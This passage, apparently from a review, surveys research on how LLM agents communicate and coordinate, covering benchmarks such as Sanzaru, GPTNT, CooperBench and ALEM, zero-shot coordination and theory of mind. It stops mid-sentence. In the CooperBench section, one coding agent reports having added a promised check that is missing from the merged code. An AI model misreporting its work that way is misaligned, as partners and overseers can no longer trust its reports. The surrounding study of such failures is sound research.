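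The designers of Colored Trails saw this problem early and aimed for a middle level of complexity. Gal and colleagues argue that in rich simulations, such as robot football or simulated trading, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because it misunderstood the domain or made poor decisions. On the project's website, the designers add that behaviour in very simple tasks tends to become artificial.

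Gal and colleagues found evidence for that second worry, at least in people. They gave 32 people the same negotiation problems in one of two forms. Half played Colored Trails, a board game, and half chose from a table listing the payoffs of each possible deal. The people with the table offered their counterparts an average gain of 36 points, compared with 47.6 in the board game. They also more often proposed the most self-serving deal that a purely rational counterpart would accept (57 times, compared with 13). Visible payoffs alone do not explain the difference, because another group that played the board game with the payoffs available to look up made offers about as generous as those of the original board game players.

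## What does communication require when agents see different things?

Suppose again that one haulier owns both lorries at the loading dock, so neither agent has a reason to lie. One lorry is stuck in traffic, and only its agent knows. The agents have to complete six steps for that fact to help. The first agent has to notice that the second doesn't know about the delay, choose what to send (the new arrival time, but not the name of the road), and encode it for the channel, which might be a booking form that accepts only slot numbers. The second agent has to interpret the entry correctly, confirm that it has understood, and take the early slot in time.

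Bandwidth is how much a channel can carry, and latency is the delay before a message can affect what the receiver does. Agents need less bandwidth when they have more common ground, meaning things they both know and can each rely on the other knowing. Even if both agents know that "slot 3" means 9 a.m., the first still has to state the time unless it can rely on the second knowing this. A confirmation adds to common ground but requires another message and adds another delay.

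### When a task really tests communication

A task tests communication only if each agent holds knowledge that is necessary for success but not sufficient. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the building game Minecraft. Two agents have to fill an order for a crafting table. One sees the order, and the other sees which of them has to build the table. If the second agent is the builder, the first should hand over planks. Otherwise the first should build the table and hand it over.

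Both cases look the same to the first agent. If it hands over planks with probability p, it is right with probability p in one case and 1 − p in the other. When the cases are equally likely, its average success without a message is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p it picks. Any score reliably above one half shows that information got across.

Dividing information between agents does not make communication necessary if they can succeed by trial and error. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models on a game in which two agents, each holding some of the clues, had 30 moves to sort objects into four bins. The best pair that could both request and share information, built on Llama 3.1 8B, finished 58.7% of games. A version of the same model that could not communicate finished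 84.7%, largely by trying placements until one worked.

An agent may also already know what its partner is supposed to tell it. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) uses the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player sees a bomb and the other holds the manual for defusing it. Without a partner or the manual, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still solved all ten bombs that had only a simple wire puzzle, compared with 13.8% for random play. The game has been popular since 2015, and the model had evidently learned its rules in training.

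### Three agents with different senses

In *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026), three agents that perceive and communicate in different ways have to defuse a bomb. Guessing is risky because a wrong cut ends the game. Deaf sees the bomb and can speak and gesture, but can't hear. Mute holds the manual and can hear and see gestures, but can communicate only by gesturing, using 42 hand symbols that have no set meaning. Blind holds the wire cutters and can hear and speak, but can't see.

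In the simplest puzzles, the colour of a light determines which wire to cut. Deaf says the light is green. Mute looks up green in the manual, finds that it means the red wire, and has to convey "red" by gesture. Deaf sees that the red wire is third and tells Blind to cut wire 3. The team also loses if it runs out of rounds, and the agents don't know how many they have.

The benchmark has 120 puzzles in seven families, six of which add a complication to this basic relay. Seven models played 72 of the puzzles three times each, in teams of three copies of the same model, and won 49% of the 1,512 games. Gemini 3.8 Flash won 86%, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash (63%), GPT-5.6 Terra (55%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (49%), GPT-5.6 Luna (41%), Claude Sonnet 5 (29%) and Qwen 3.8 Flash (20%). To save money, Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for the DeepSeek, Claude and Qwen models. Qwen's win rate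 rose from 20% to 60% with unlimited reasoning, so the ranking partly reflects the settings.

They also gave GPT-5.6 Luna every view, the manual and the cutters, and had it play alone.

| Family | Complication | Average of seven models | Luna as a team | Luna alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 65% | 60% | 91% |
| Carving | Agents have to describe a symbol that has no name | 45% | 44% | 100% |
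| Flashing Light | The light keeps changing, and its colour at the moment of the cut counts | 26% | 11% | 100% |
| Flashback | Agents have to count flashes that soon drop out of their chat history | 29% | 33% | 41% |
| Shuffle Wires | The wires change places after each cut | 71% | 81% | 93% |
| Haystack | Most parts of the bomb are irrelevant | 45% | 30% | 100% |
| Bait | Text on the bomb conflicts with the manual | 65% | 33% | 100% |
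| All | | 49% | 41% | 90% |

Luna could solve most of these puzzles alone, so its team lost mainly because the agents had to divide the work. Flashback is the exception, since Luna forgot the count even when alone. Latency matters in Flashing Light. If Mute works out the answer for the current colour, the light may have changed by the time Blind cuts, so the agents have to predict when the message will arrive and give the answer for the colour showing then.

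Agents can win some puzzles without communicating. On the simplest Carving puzzles, with three wires and one cut, the seven models won 35% of the time on average, about as often as they would by cutting a wire at random.

Li and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 5 read all 771 lost games and name the decisive failure in each. The copies attributed about 60% of the losses to communication: the team had no shared code, an agent misread the code, a fact never reached the agent that needed it, or the exchange took too many rounds. They attributed about 25% to errors of reasoning. In most of the rest, an agent had the right instruction but kept asking for confirmation. Pairs of copies agreed 86% of the time, but they may share the same biases, and a person checked only 157 of the games. Luna's results alone and in a team are firmer evidence that communication was the main obstacle, though they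 cover only one model.

The agents often failed to account for what their teammates could perceive. In 67% of lost games, an agent relied on an ability that a teammate lacked, for example by naming a colour to Blind. In 19%, an agent spoke to Deaf or gestured to Blind, even though its prompt included a warning that this wouldn't work. Agents also made this second mistake in 11% of the games they won.

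Two codes that GPT-5.6 Terra used show why common ground matters. In one game, Mute tapped out three colours in Morse code without prior agreement, and Deaf understood at once because both copies of the model had learned Morse in training. In another, Mute invented a code that fitted the whole manual into 21 gestures, but explained it only in its private notes. Deaf mistook the gestures for coordinates in a grid of letters, decided they spelled "THE", and spent the remaining rounds asking for more letters.

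A Gemini team found a way for Mute to send the answer directly to Blind, which the designers had overlooked. Blind can't see gestures but receives a blank for each one, so Mute sent two gestures to mean "wire 2" and Blind counted the blanks. The game's hints to the agents wrongly implied that the answer could reach Blind only through Deaf.

### Talking against the clock

Agents in Sanzaru can think for as long as they like between rounds, but in GPTNT the bomb's timer keeps running while the models write, so a long message or thought uses up time. Parekh and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 27B and InternVL 3.5 38B, each paired with a copy of itself, on ten bombs with 34 puzzles in total. No pair defused a bomb, and the five pairs together solved 15 puzzles. Ten pairs of people each defused an average of 2.8 bombs and solved an average of 20.8 puzzles,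 though they had the advantage of speaking instead of typing.

Stopping the timer while the models wrote helped only a little. With the timer stopped, Sonnet and GPT-5.2 each defused one bomb. On easier bombs with a single puzzle, the average success rate rose from 9.5% to 24.4%, so latency explains some of the failures but not most of them.

It is less clear that communication explains the rest. With the timer stopped, single agents that had both the bomb and the manual solved 25.1% of the one-puzzle bombs. Parekh and colleagues compare this with 20.9%, the average for all pairings of the five models, and conclude that the communication channel causes errors. But models paired with copies of themselves solved 24.4%, almost as many as they solved alone. The models seem to have struggled mostly with the puzzles themselves, so GPTNT tests communication less directly than Sanzaru does, at least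 until models get better at the puzzles.

Communication did matter in the keypad puzzle, where the players have to describe unfamiliar symbols to each other. Gemini and GPT-5.2 called one symbol a "smiley face", while Qwen called it a "magnet". Pairs of copies solved 36% of these puzzles, while the averages imply that pairs of different models solved only about 17%. Copies of a model use the same names for things, whereas different models have to work out what the other's names mean. The models also rarely noticed ambiguity. In a separate test with pictures of the bomb, when a description fitted several parts, they recognised this only 7.3% of the time.

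Zhu and colleagues tried to save time by changing what a message contains. In GenCoord, an agent sends a short code that lists the next steps for itself and its partner, such as "I hand over planks, you build the table and put it in the chest". Ordinary software can check this plan and carry out the partner's half without calling a language model again.

They trained a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to use this code, free-form dialogue or JSON (a common data format with labelled fields). All three versions completed all 128 tasks. The median time to agreement was 2.3 seconds with the short code and 7.1 seconds with dialogue. JSON also took 7.1 seconds, even though it carried the same fields as the short code, so the time saving came from brevity and not from structure alone. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, dialogue produced 2.8 times as much text as the code for almost the same success rate (766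 of 768 tasks, compared with all 768 for the code).

These agents could be so brief because the designers had given both the same list of skills and the same notation. Sanzaru teams had to build that common ground during the game. Zhu and colleagues also tested only pairs of agents in unchanging worlds where every message arrived.

A message can be wrong even if it is clear and the partner carries it out faithfully. In one test, Zhu and colleagues reversed a partner's reply about who should build the table. The DeepSeek agents fulfilled all 403 agreements they formed but completed none of the 480 tasks as assigned.

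### Agreeing and still failing

Programmers who share a code base also see different things, because each works on a separate copy. In each of *CooperBench*'s 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same program. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's edits. Software then merges their work and tests both features. In the January 2026 version, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

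Dividing the work does not have to lower success rates this much. The October 2026 revision of *CooperBench* reports that pairs of human developers completed nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents completed three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when working in pairs.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps sending messages to each other. Messages reduced merge conflicts, which happen when two agents change the same lines. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of attempts that opened with a message about plans and in 51.5% of those that didn't. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. But removing the message channel did not significantly change any model's success rate.

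This is probably because the agents agreed more on where to edit than on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use. Their edits merged cleanly, but the program failed.

Agents also broke their commitments, which the researchers identified as the main cause of 32% of the 50 failed attempts they read. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had no way to find out in time. In another 42%, an agent clearly explained its plans but its partner carried on as if it hadn't. The remaining 26% came from poor exchange of information. These percentages are shares of failed attempts, so they don't measure how often agents broke their promises overall.

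### Does more talk help?

Communication helps when a task depends on it, as in AgentWorld, where teams did much worse without messages. Among the sorting agents that Peng and colleagues trained, the kind of message also mattered. With Llama 3.1 8B, pairs that could only volunteer clues finished 37.0% of games, while pairs that could share clues only when asked finished 56.7%. About 79% of the volunteered clues were redundant, compared with fewer than 1% of the requested clues.

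In CooperBench, by contrast, agents that ran into conflicts had asked more questions per plan they announced. An agent already in trouble has more to ask about, so this doesn't show that questions do harm. Similarly, players in GPTNT sent more messages in games they lost through mistakes than in games they won.

Advice on how to communicate can make teams perform worse. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna hints about Sanzaru at several levels of detail. Its teams won 40.7% of games with no hints and 20.8% with the most detailed ones, which named the routes between the agents and told the Deaf agent to invent a code first. With those detailed hints, teams made fewer wrong cuts but ran out of rounds twice as often.

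*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether communication helps. Two coding agents receive separate requests from different people. In "contradictory" pairs, the requests affect the same code. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants it in descending order. One solution can satisfy both requests, but combining two separate solutions fails. In "complementary" pairs, the two halves have to fit together, and neither passes the test alone. These results are for Claude Opus 4.8, with cost measured relative to one agent that handles both requests.

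| Set-up | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost (contradictory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Aware, but no messages | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Free messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Agreed checkpoints in a shared file | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| Agreed checkpoints with private inboxes | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
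| Messages, plus the other agent's request in full | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Messages improved results modestly but raised the cost, and many differences between neighbouring rows are too small to be reliable. Three open-weight models, each tested in two coding tools, showed the same pattern. On contradictory tasks, they averaged 19% when they knew about each other but couldn't exchange messages, and 24% when they could message freely.

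The largest gain came from showing each agent the other's request, which the agents could have shared in their first messages. Both agents in that condition were also told to solve the two problems together, so the extra information may not explain the whole gain. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents usually raised the right topics but often read messages too late, or not at all. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but still failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

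Working in turn did almost as well as sharing the full requests and cost less than half as much. The second agent didn't need a description of the first one's code because it could read the finished code itself. Working in turn becomes impractical when hundreds of agents have to wait for each other.

Better organisation may recover more of the performance agents lose when working together than extra messages do. *Relic* (2026) presents a system for organising teams of agents and tests it on CooperBench. On 47 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone, 13 times as an ordinary pair and 28 times as a pair under Relic. The sample is too small to show that two agents beat one, but it shows that the same model can work in a pair without losing half its success rate.

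## How do agents coordinate when they have agreed nothing in advance?

The link between the two agents at the loading dock might fail before they exchange a message. If one haulier owns both lorries, the agents then only have to choose the same timetable.

To coordinate without prior agreement, agents need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to act together that works only if everybody follows the same one. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both conventions. If two firms owned the lorries, they would also have to bargain over which convention to use.

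Agents without a convention may still find a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them for reasons outside the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York City would go to meet. Any place works if both choose it, so each friend looks for one that the other will think of. This fails when different options stand out to different agents. At the dock, one agent might find "heaviest load first" obvious while the other settles on "first booked, first in".

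Some tasks require the agents to do different things. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes a video of two Waymo driverless cars that hesitate at a narrow passage because each is trying to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but two cars with the same cautious software get stuck because each does whatever the other does. To break the symmetry, one car has to lead and the other has to follow. The cars can decide which one leads by a visible difference, such as which arrived first, if both apply it in the same way. Otherwise they can choose at random. If each car goes or waits with probability ½ on every turn, their choices differ half the time, so they need two turns on average. Random choice helps much less when the agents get only one attempt.

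### Other-play and the lever game

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a partner without having practiced together. In 2020, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* framed this as a problem for AI developers who build agents separately, for games they can't foresee. The developers can agree on a learning rule, which is a general method for turning a game into a policy, but not on the policies themselves. The problem is to decide which learning rule they should choose.

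The cross-play score measures how well a choice works. In a game with two roles, agents i and j play both ways round, and the score is the average:

cross-play score = ½ [J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2)],

where J is the average payoff.

The lever game shows how far cross-play scores can fall below self-play scores. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1. Agents from separate training runs have settled on the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 when paired. Without labels, nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other, so two agents that have not trained together can reliably match only by pulling the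 0.9 lever, which ordinary self-play training would never choose.

Other-play is a learning rule that does choose it. It looks for the pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, that maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. During training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game in every episode. One agent's "lever 3" may be its partner's "lever 7", so if both agents always pull the one they see as lever 3, they choose the same lever only one time in nine. If both pull the 0.9-point lever, they match every time.

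Choosing the tenth lever works only if the partner has followed the same reasoning. An agent trained to join teams of self-play agents would choose among the nine better levers at random, because those partners never pull the tenth. Other-play also needs someone to specify the game's symmetries, and it makes no use of what labels mean.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that several incompatible policies can tie for the best other-play score. For example, two agents might play two rounds with just two levers, each worth 1, and see the result of the first round. If they choose the same lever in the first round, both could then repeat their choice or both could switch. Both rules earn the same score and work however the levers are labelled, but an agent that repeats will fail to match a partner that switches.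 Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain part of the gap that remained between other-play agents' self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi.

"A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" proves that other-play becomes optimal if all agents break ties in the same way. But a shared tie-breaking rule is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to do without. The paper concludes that the original problem needs restating, and proposes a version in which developers can share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds.

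### When a signal is worth the risk

In Cat and Dog, a game from the *Off-Belief Learning* paper, the players can avoid relying on a convention, but at a price. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob is on the other side of a wall. Alice has four options:

- turn on a light that Bob can see, for free
- leave the light off, also for free
- remove the wall, which costs the pair 5 points
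- end the game, which earns the pair 1 point

Bob can then guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if the guess is right and loses them 10 if it is wrong, or decline to guess, which earns them half a point.

If both players know that "on" means "cat", they score 10 every time, and they would do just as well if "on" meant "dog". If Alice removes the wall instead, she loses 5 points, but Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so they score 5 in total.

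Suppose Bob acts on the light and shares Alice's convention with probability q. Signalling then earns an average of

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

Signalling earns more on average than the 5 from ending the game at once only if q is above 0.75. If Alice has no idea which convention Bob uses, q is ½ and signalling earns 0 on average.

Agents that each follow their own habit coordinate reliably only if a large majority share the same habit. Suppose a share p of agents read "on" as "cat" and the rest read it as "dog". Two agents drawn at random then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which exceeds 0.75 only when more than about 85% of agents have the same habit.

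### Language models in small games

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on Cat and Dog and eight other small games, each designed to isolate one or two coordination problems. The models acted either as text agents, which read the rules and chose a move when their turn came, or as code agents, which wrote a program in advance to cover both roles. The researchers told the agents that their partners would come from elsewhere and asked for policies that would work well with them. They also warned the code agents against incompatible conventions and arbitrary symmetry breaking.

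Five models wrote programs as code agents: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. These are their average scores in four of the games:

| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions (a ten-round Cat and Dog) | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
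| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | none |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed (signalling a card) | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In Cat and Dog, programs by different models failed in about half of their games and did worse together than if Alice had ended the game immediately. The middle column is the least reliable because it is based on only three pairs of programs per model. Gemini's separate programs were always compatible with each other and scored 10, while Claude's were mostly incompatible and averaged −7.5.

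The models' explanations show how these clashes arose. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players use a square and a circle to signal whether a blue or a red lever is correct. Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek each chose a sensible rule, but no two of the rules were compatible. Grok matched shapes to levers in the order the prompt listed them, so the square meant blue. Gemini matched them alphabetically, so the circle meant blue. DeepSeek's program revealed the answer in the first round, then used the square for "same lever as last time" and the circle for "changed".

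Narrow Tunnel recreates the Waymo standoff. Two agents have to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle tile holds only one agent, and they lose a point every turn until they do. Claude Opus 4.5 decided that the agent heading right should wait, while GPT-5.2 decided that it should go first. If Claude's agent heads right, both agents wait. If Claude's agent heads left, both try to enter the middle tile and block each other.

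Text agents had similar trouble, even though they could reason again at every move. In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted that nothing favoured either meaning of the light, but it chose "on means cat" to avoid the 5-point penalty for removing the wall. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, considered "on means dog" the natural reading, and the pair lost 10 points.

When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times, several models had no usable convention. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the cautious solution, which was to remove the wall as Alice and decline to guess from an unexplained light as Bob.

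The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy, even though a copy presumably finds the same convention natural. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and turned the light on for both animals.

Changing the wording also affected play, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the light could be red or blue instead of on or off, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also became more likely to end the game immediately, particularly after Hayler and colleagues translated the rules into German. Translation can also break alphabetical conventions, because "cat" comes before "dog" but "Hund" comes before "Katze". Two agents could apply the same sorting rule to the same website and still choose differently because they had read it in different languages.

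### More reasoning and newer models

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because the extra reasoning more often led it to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend. Among newer models, reasoning made Alice more cautious:

| Model as Alice | Removed the wall, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
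|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Among the Gemini models, the older Gemini 3 Pro consistently signalled, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is the score for removing the wall and guessing correctly. Newer models are therefore not reliably better at zero-shot coordination, at least in this game.

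Removing the wall is the best choice only if the partner's convention is unpredictable. Language models might share enough habits to make signalling worthwhile. They did in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the first player can signal which of two cards it holds by playing A or C, or play B for a safe 8 points. The models converged on playing A for card 1 and C for card 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points. An other-play agent, which ignores labels, would have played B and scored 8.

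Text agents were also good at Hint-Guess, in which one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. They scored as well as people, who average 0.75 out of 1, and used the same clues, such as similarity between cards. Code agents did poorly because they fell back on sorting rules.

Labels can also hinder coordination. In another game, agents could meet at the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or at a lever marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward. Either lever would have been a good focal point without the other.

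### Shared written principles

Developers might not agree on a convention for every situation, but they could agree on how their agents should treat conventions. Hayler and colleagues put this kind of agreement into a text, called a coordination-friendly definition, that agents receive as part of their prompt. It is close to the high-level idea that Treutlein and colleagues had in mind, which developers share without sharing code. The handwritten version of the definition rules out a policy if its signals could be swapped for equivalent ones, or if two players in the same position could swap roles.

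In Cat and Dog, the principles raised the average score for programs written by different models from −0.51 to 4.46 and cut their failure rate from 51% to 1%. Hayler and colleagues also tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 as text agents in all 16 pairings, with five games each. The pairings averaged 3.3 points without the principles and exactly 5 with them. Giving the models worked examples of good coordination in three other games raised the average to 4.3, but some pairs still failed.

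In other games, the principles could make agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the principles, and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, both scored 50, because Alice revealed the answer in every round and the pair never built a convention from experience. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the models already shared a convention, the code agents' cross-play score fell from 9.53 to 7.10 with the principles.

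Brittle Bridge shows why a ban on arbitrary roles can't be absolute. Two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, which loses them 1,000 points. One of them has to go first, and it doesn't matter which. With the principles, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast often waited for each other, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. Their average score still improved, from about −150 to −16, because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

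Hayler and colleagues think too much caution is better than too much confidence. They are right about Cat and Dog when q is near ½, but in general the better choice depends on the payoffs and on how many habits the agents share. Agents that followed a principle of estimating q, instead of avoiding every arbitrary convention, could in theory do well both when caution is better and when confidence is.

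The researchers found a second version by automated search, and it comes closer to this. They had GPT-5.4 propose and revise principles, and kept those that helped separately written Grok programs work together in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. Under the final version, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations their partner could plausibly make. It is about a third as long as the handwritten version and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent. Gains between different models were modest, and for models other than Grok, pairs of programs written by the same model worked together no better.

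### Coordinating roles and timing in a larger world

The agents in these games make only a few kinds of choice. In a longer task, agents have to work out repeatedly who should do what, and when. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* presents ALEM, a test world where three agents gather resources, make tools, build and fight monsters across nine levels. The agents can message each other, but they start without a shared plan.

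ALEM's tasks differ in how closely agents have to time their actions with each other. In the tasks with the loosest timing, one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe that a teammate uses much later. In a handover, one agent starts to mine a block and another has to finish mining it within a few steps. In a synchronous task, two or three agents have to act on the same target in the same step. Some synchronous tasks fail unless enough agents take part. Others reward an agent that acts alone but give a larger reward for joint action, as in the Stag Hunt.

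A single parameter, α, sets the difficulty of coordination without changing the map or the number of opportunities to coordinate. At the Easy setting (α = 0.3), handover windows last 9 to 17 steps. At Hard (α = 0.9), they last 3 to 6 steps, and more of the joint tasks need all three agents. The parameter also affects role allocation. Each agent is a forager, miner or warrior and always succeeds at its own role's actions. It succeeds at other roles' actions with probability 1 − α, so a non-specialist needs an average of 1.4 attempts at Easy and 10 at Hard.

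Thirteen models played in teams of three copies. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward, which the researchers calculated separately for coordination, for other achievements ("base") and for the total. These are the results for Hard:

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
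| Average of all 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Best reinforcement-learning agents, after a billion steps of training | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Scripted team that sees everything | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 came second among the models on base reward but far behind the much smaller Gemma 4 26B on coordination, so a model can play the game well without being good at working with others. GPT-5.4 agents traded resources the most, with 48.9 trades per game compared with 29.3 for Gemini, but they revived fallen teammates half as often.

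A 6% average is less bad than it sounds, because nobody knows how much of the maximum is attainable. The scripted team, which could see the whole map and controlled all three players, reached only 31% even at Easy. The models averaged about 6% at all three difficulty settings, while the trained agents' total fell from 21.4% at Easy to 15.3% at Hard. Most of the models apparently coordinated too little for tighter timing to lower their scores much. They did better on handovers than on synchronous tasks. On the synchronous tasks that fail without enough agents, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward, and no other model earned more than 9%.

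The three people were members of the research team, shared a keyboard and could talk freely. On Hard, they stopped after 455 of the 10,000 possible steps, with all their characters alive, and had already beaten every agent's total. Their coordination score was close to Gemini's, so their lead came mostly from base reward. In an Easy session, they scored 26.6% before all three characters died. Two sessions by people who know the game well can show that higher scores are possible, but not how an ordinary team would do.

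### What messages added

At Hard, removing the message channel cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Base scores changed much less. Gemini's coordination score fell to 9.7% when its reasoning was reduced to the lowest setting, or to 13.1% when its private notes were removed.

Gemini agents often used messages to coordinate where they would otherwise have needed a convention. In one message, an agent named a tree that needed three agents, assigned each teammate a side of it, and told them to act together once everyone was in place. About 36% of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages at Hard contained a question, so the agents mostly announced plans and gave instructions instead of discussing them.

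They also relied on being told when cooperation was needed. By default, the game shows agents how many of them a nearby target requires and how long a handover window will stay open. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score was only 0.7% when it had the rules of the basic game but neither these cues nor the rules for joint actions. ALEM therefore tests whether agents can organise a joint action more than whether they can notice that one is needed.

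### Teams of different models

The researchers also tested six mixed teams at Hard and compared each team's scores with the average for its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while five scored higher on base reward. Coordination scores also varied with the models' roles. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after all three models changed roles and Gemini became the miner. Both scores were below the 11.9% that the same models averaged with copies of themselves.

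Clashing conventions could explain the loss, but so could the scoring. A base achievement counts for the whole team if any agent unlocks it, so one strong model can raise the base score alone. A joint action needs every participant to do its part, so one weak model can hold back two strong ones even if all three understand each other. The all-Gemma mixed team lost the least, 1.3 points, which fits the idea that related models share habits. But six teams with 10 to 20 games each are too few to separate the two explanations.

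## What does it take to model another agent well enough to work with it?

If Birch's lorry keeps overrunning its slot at the loading dock, Amber's agent needs some idea why before it can respond well. Birch's agent may want the extra time (a goal), not know that Amber's lorry is waiting (a belief), have too few people to unload any faster (a limit on its ability), or follow a rule such as "leave when the next driver complains" (a decision rule). It may also expect Amber's agent never to complain, as part of its own model of Amber. Telling Birch's agent that Amber's lorry is waiting would correct a false belief, but it wouldn't help if Birch is short of staff.

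Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes and wants. To work with a partner, an agent often also needs to model the partner's abilities and how it makes decisions, but only in as much detail as could change its own actions. For example, if Amber's agent is going to take the late slot anyway, it gains nothing by working out why Birch is slow.

### Beliefs about beliefs

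*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses K_a(φ) to mean "agent a knows the fact φ", which holds once a has observed φ or received a message about it. These statements can be nested. If φ is "the dock is free", K_Birch(φ) means that Birch's agent knows the dock is free. K_Amber(K_Birch(φ)) means that Amber's agent knows that Birch's agent knows, so Amber's agent doesn't have to send a message. K_Birch(K_Amber(K_Birch(φ))) means that Birch's agent knows that Amber's agent knows this, so Birch's agent doesn't have to send a confirmation.

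The tasks in EnactToM stop at three levels because Juneja and colleagues consider deeper reasoning difficult even for people. Extra levels can also be useless, as in a related idea called level-k reasoning. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule, and an agent at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below. In the dock game, if a level-0 agent always goes early, level 1 goes late to avoid a block, level 2 goes early and level 3 goes late. Two agents therefore avoid each other only if one has an odd level and the other an even one. A level-3 agent with a level-1 partner fails just as two level-0 agents do. Amber's agent would do better to find out how Birch's agent decides than to add more levels.

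### Inferring a partner's type

One way to find out is to treat the partner as one of several types and work out which type best fits its behaviour:

1. List the possible types.
2. Give each type a starting probability.
3. Estimate how likely each visible action would be from each type.
4. After each observation, multiply each type's probability by the likelihood of what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
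5. Choose the action with the highest average payoff, given the new probabilities.

Suppose a reliable firm clears the dock on time on 85% of mornings and a careless one on 15%. Amber's agent starts out 80% sure that Birch is reliable. The agent can book either the slot right after Birch's, which is worth 3 if the dock is clear and 0 if it isn't, or a later slot that is always worth 1.

On the first morning, Birch is late. The probability that it is reliable becomes

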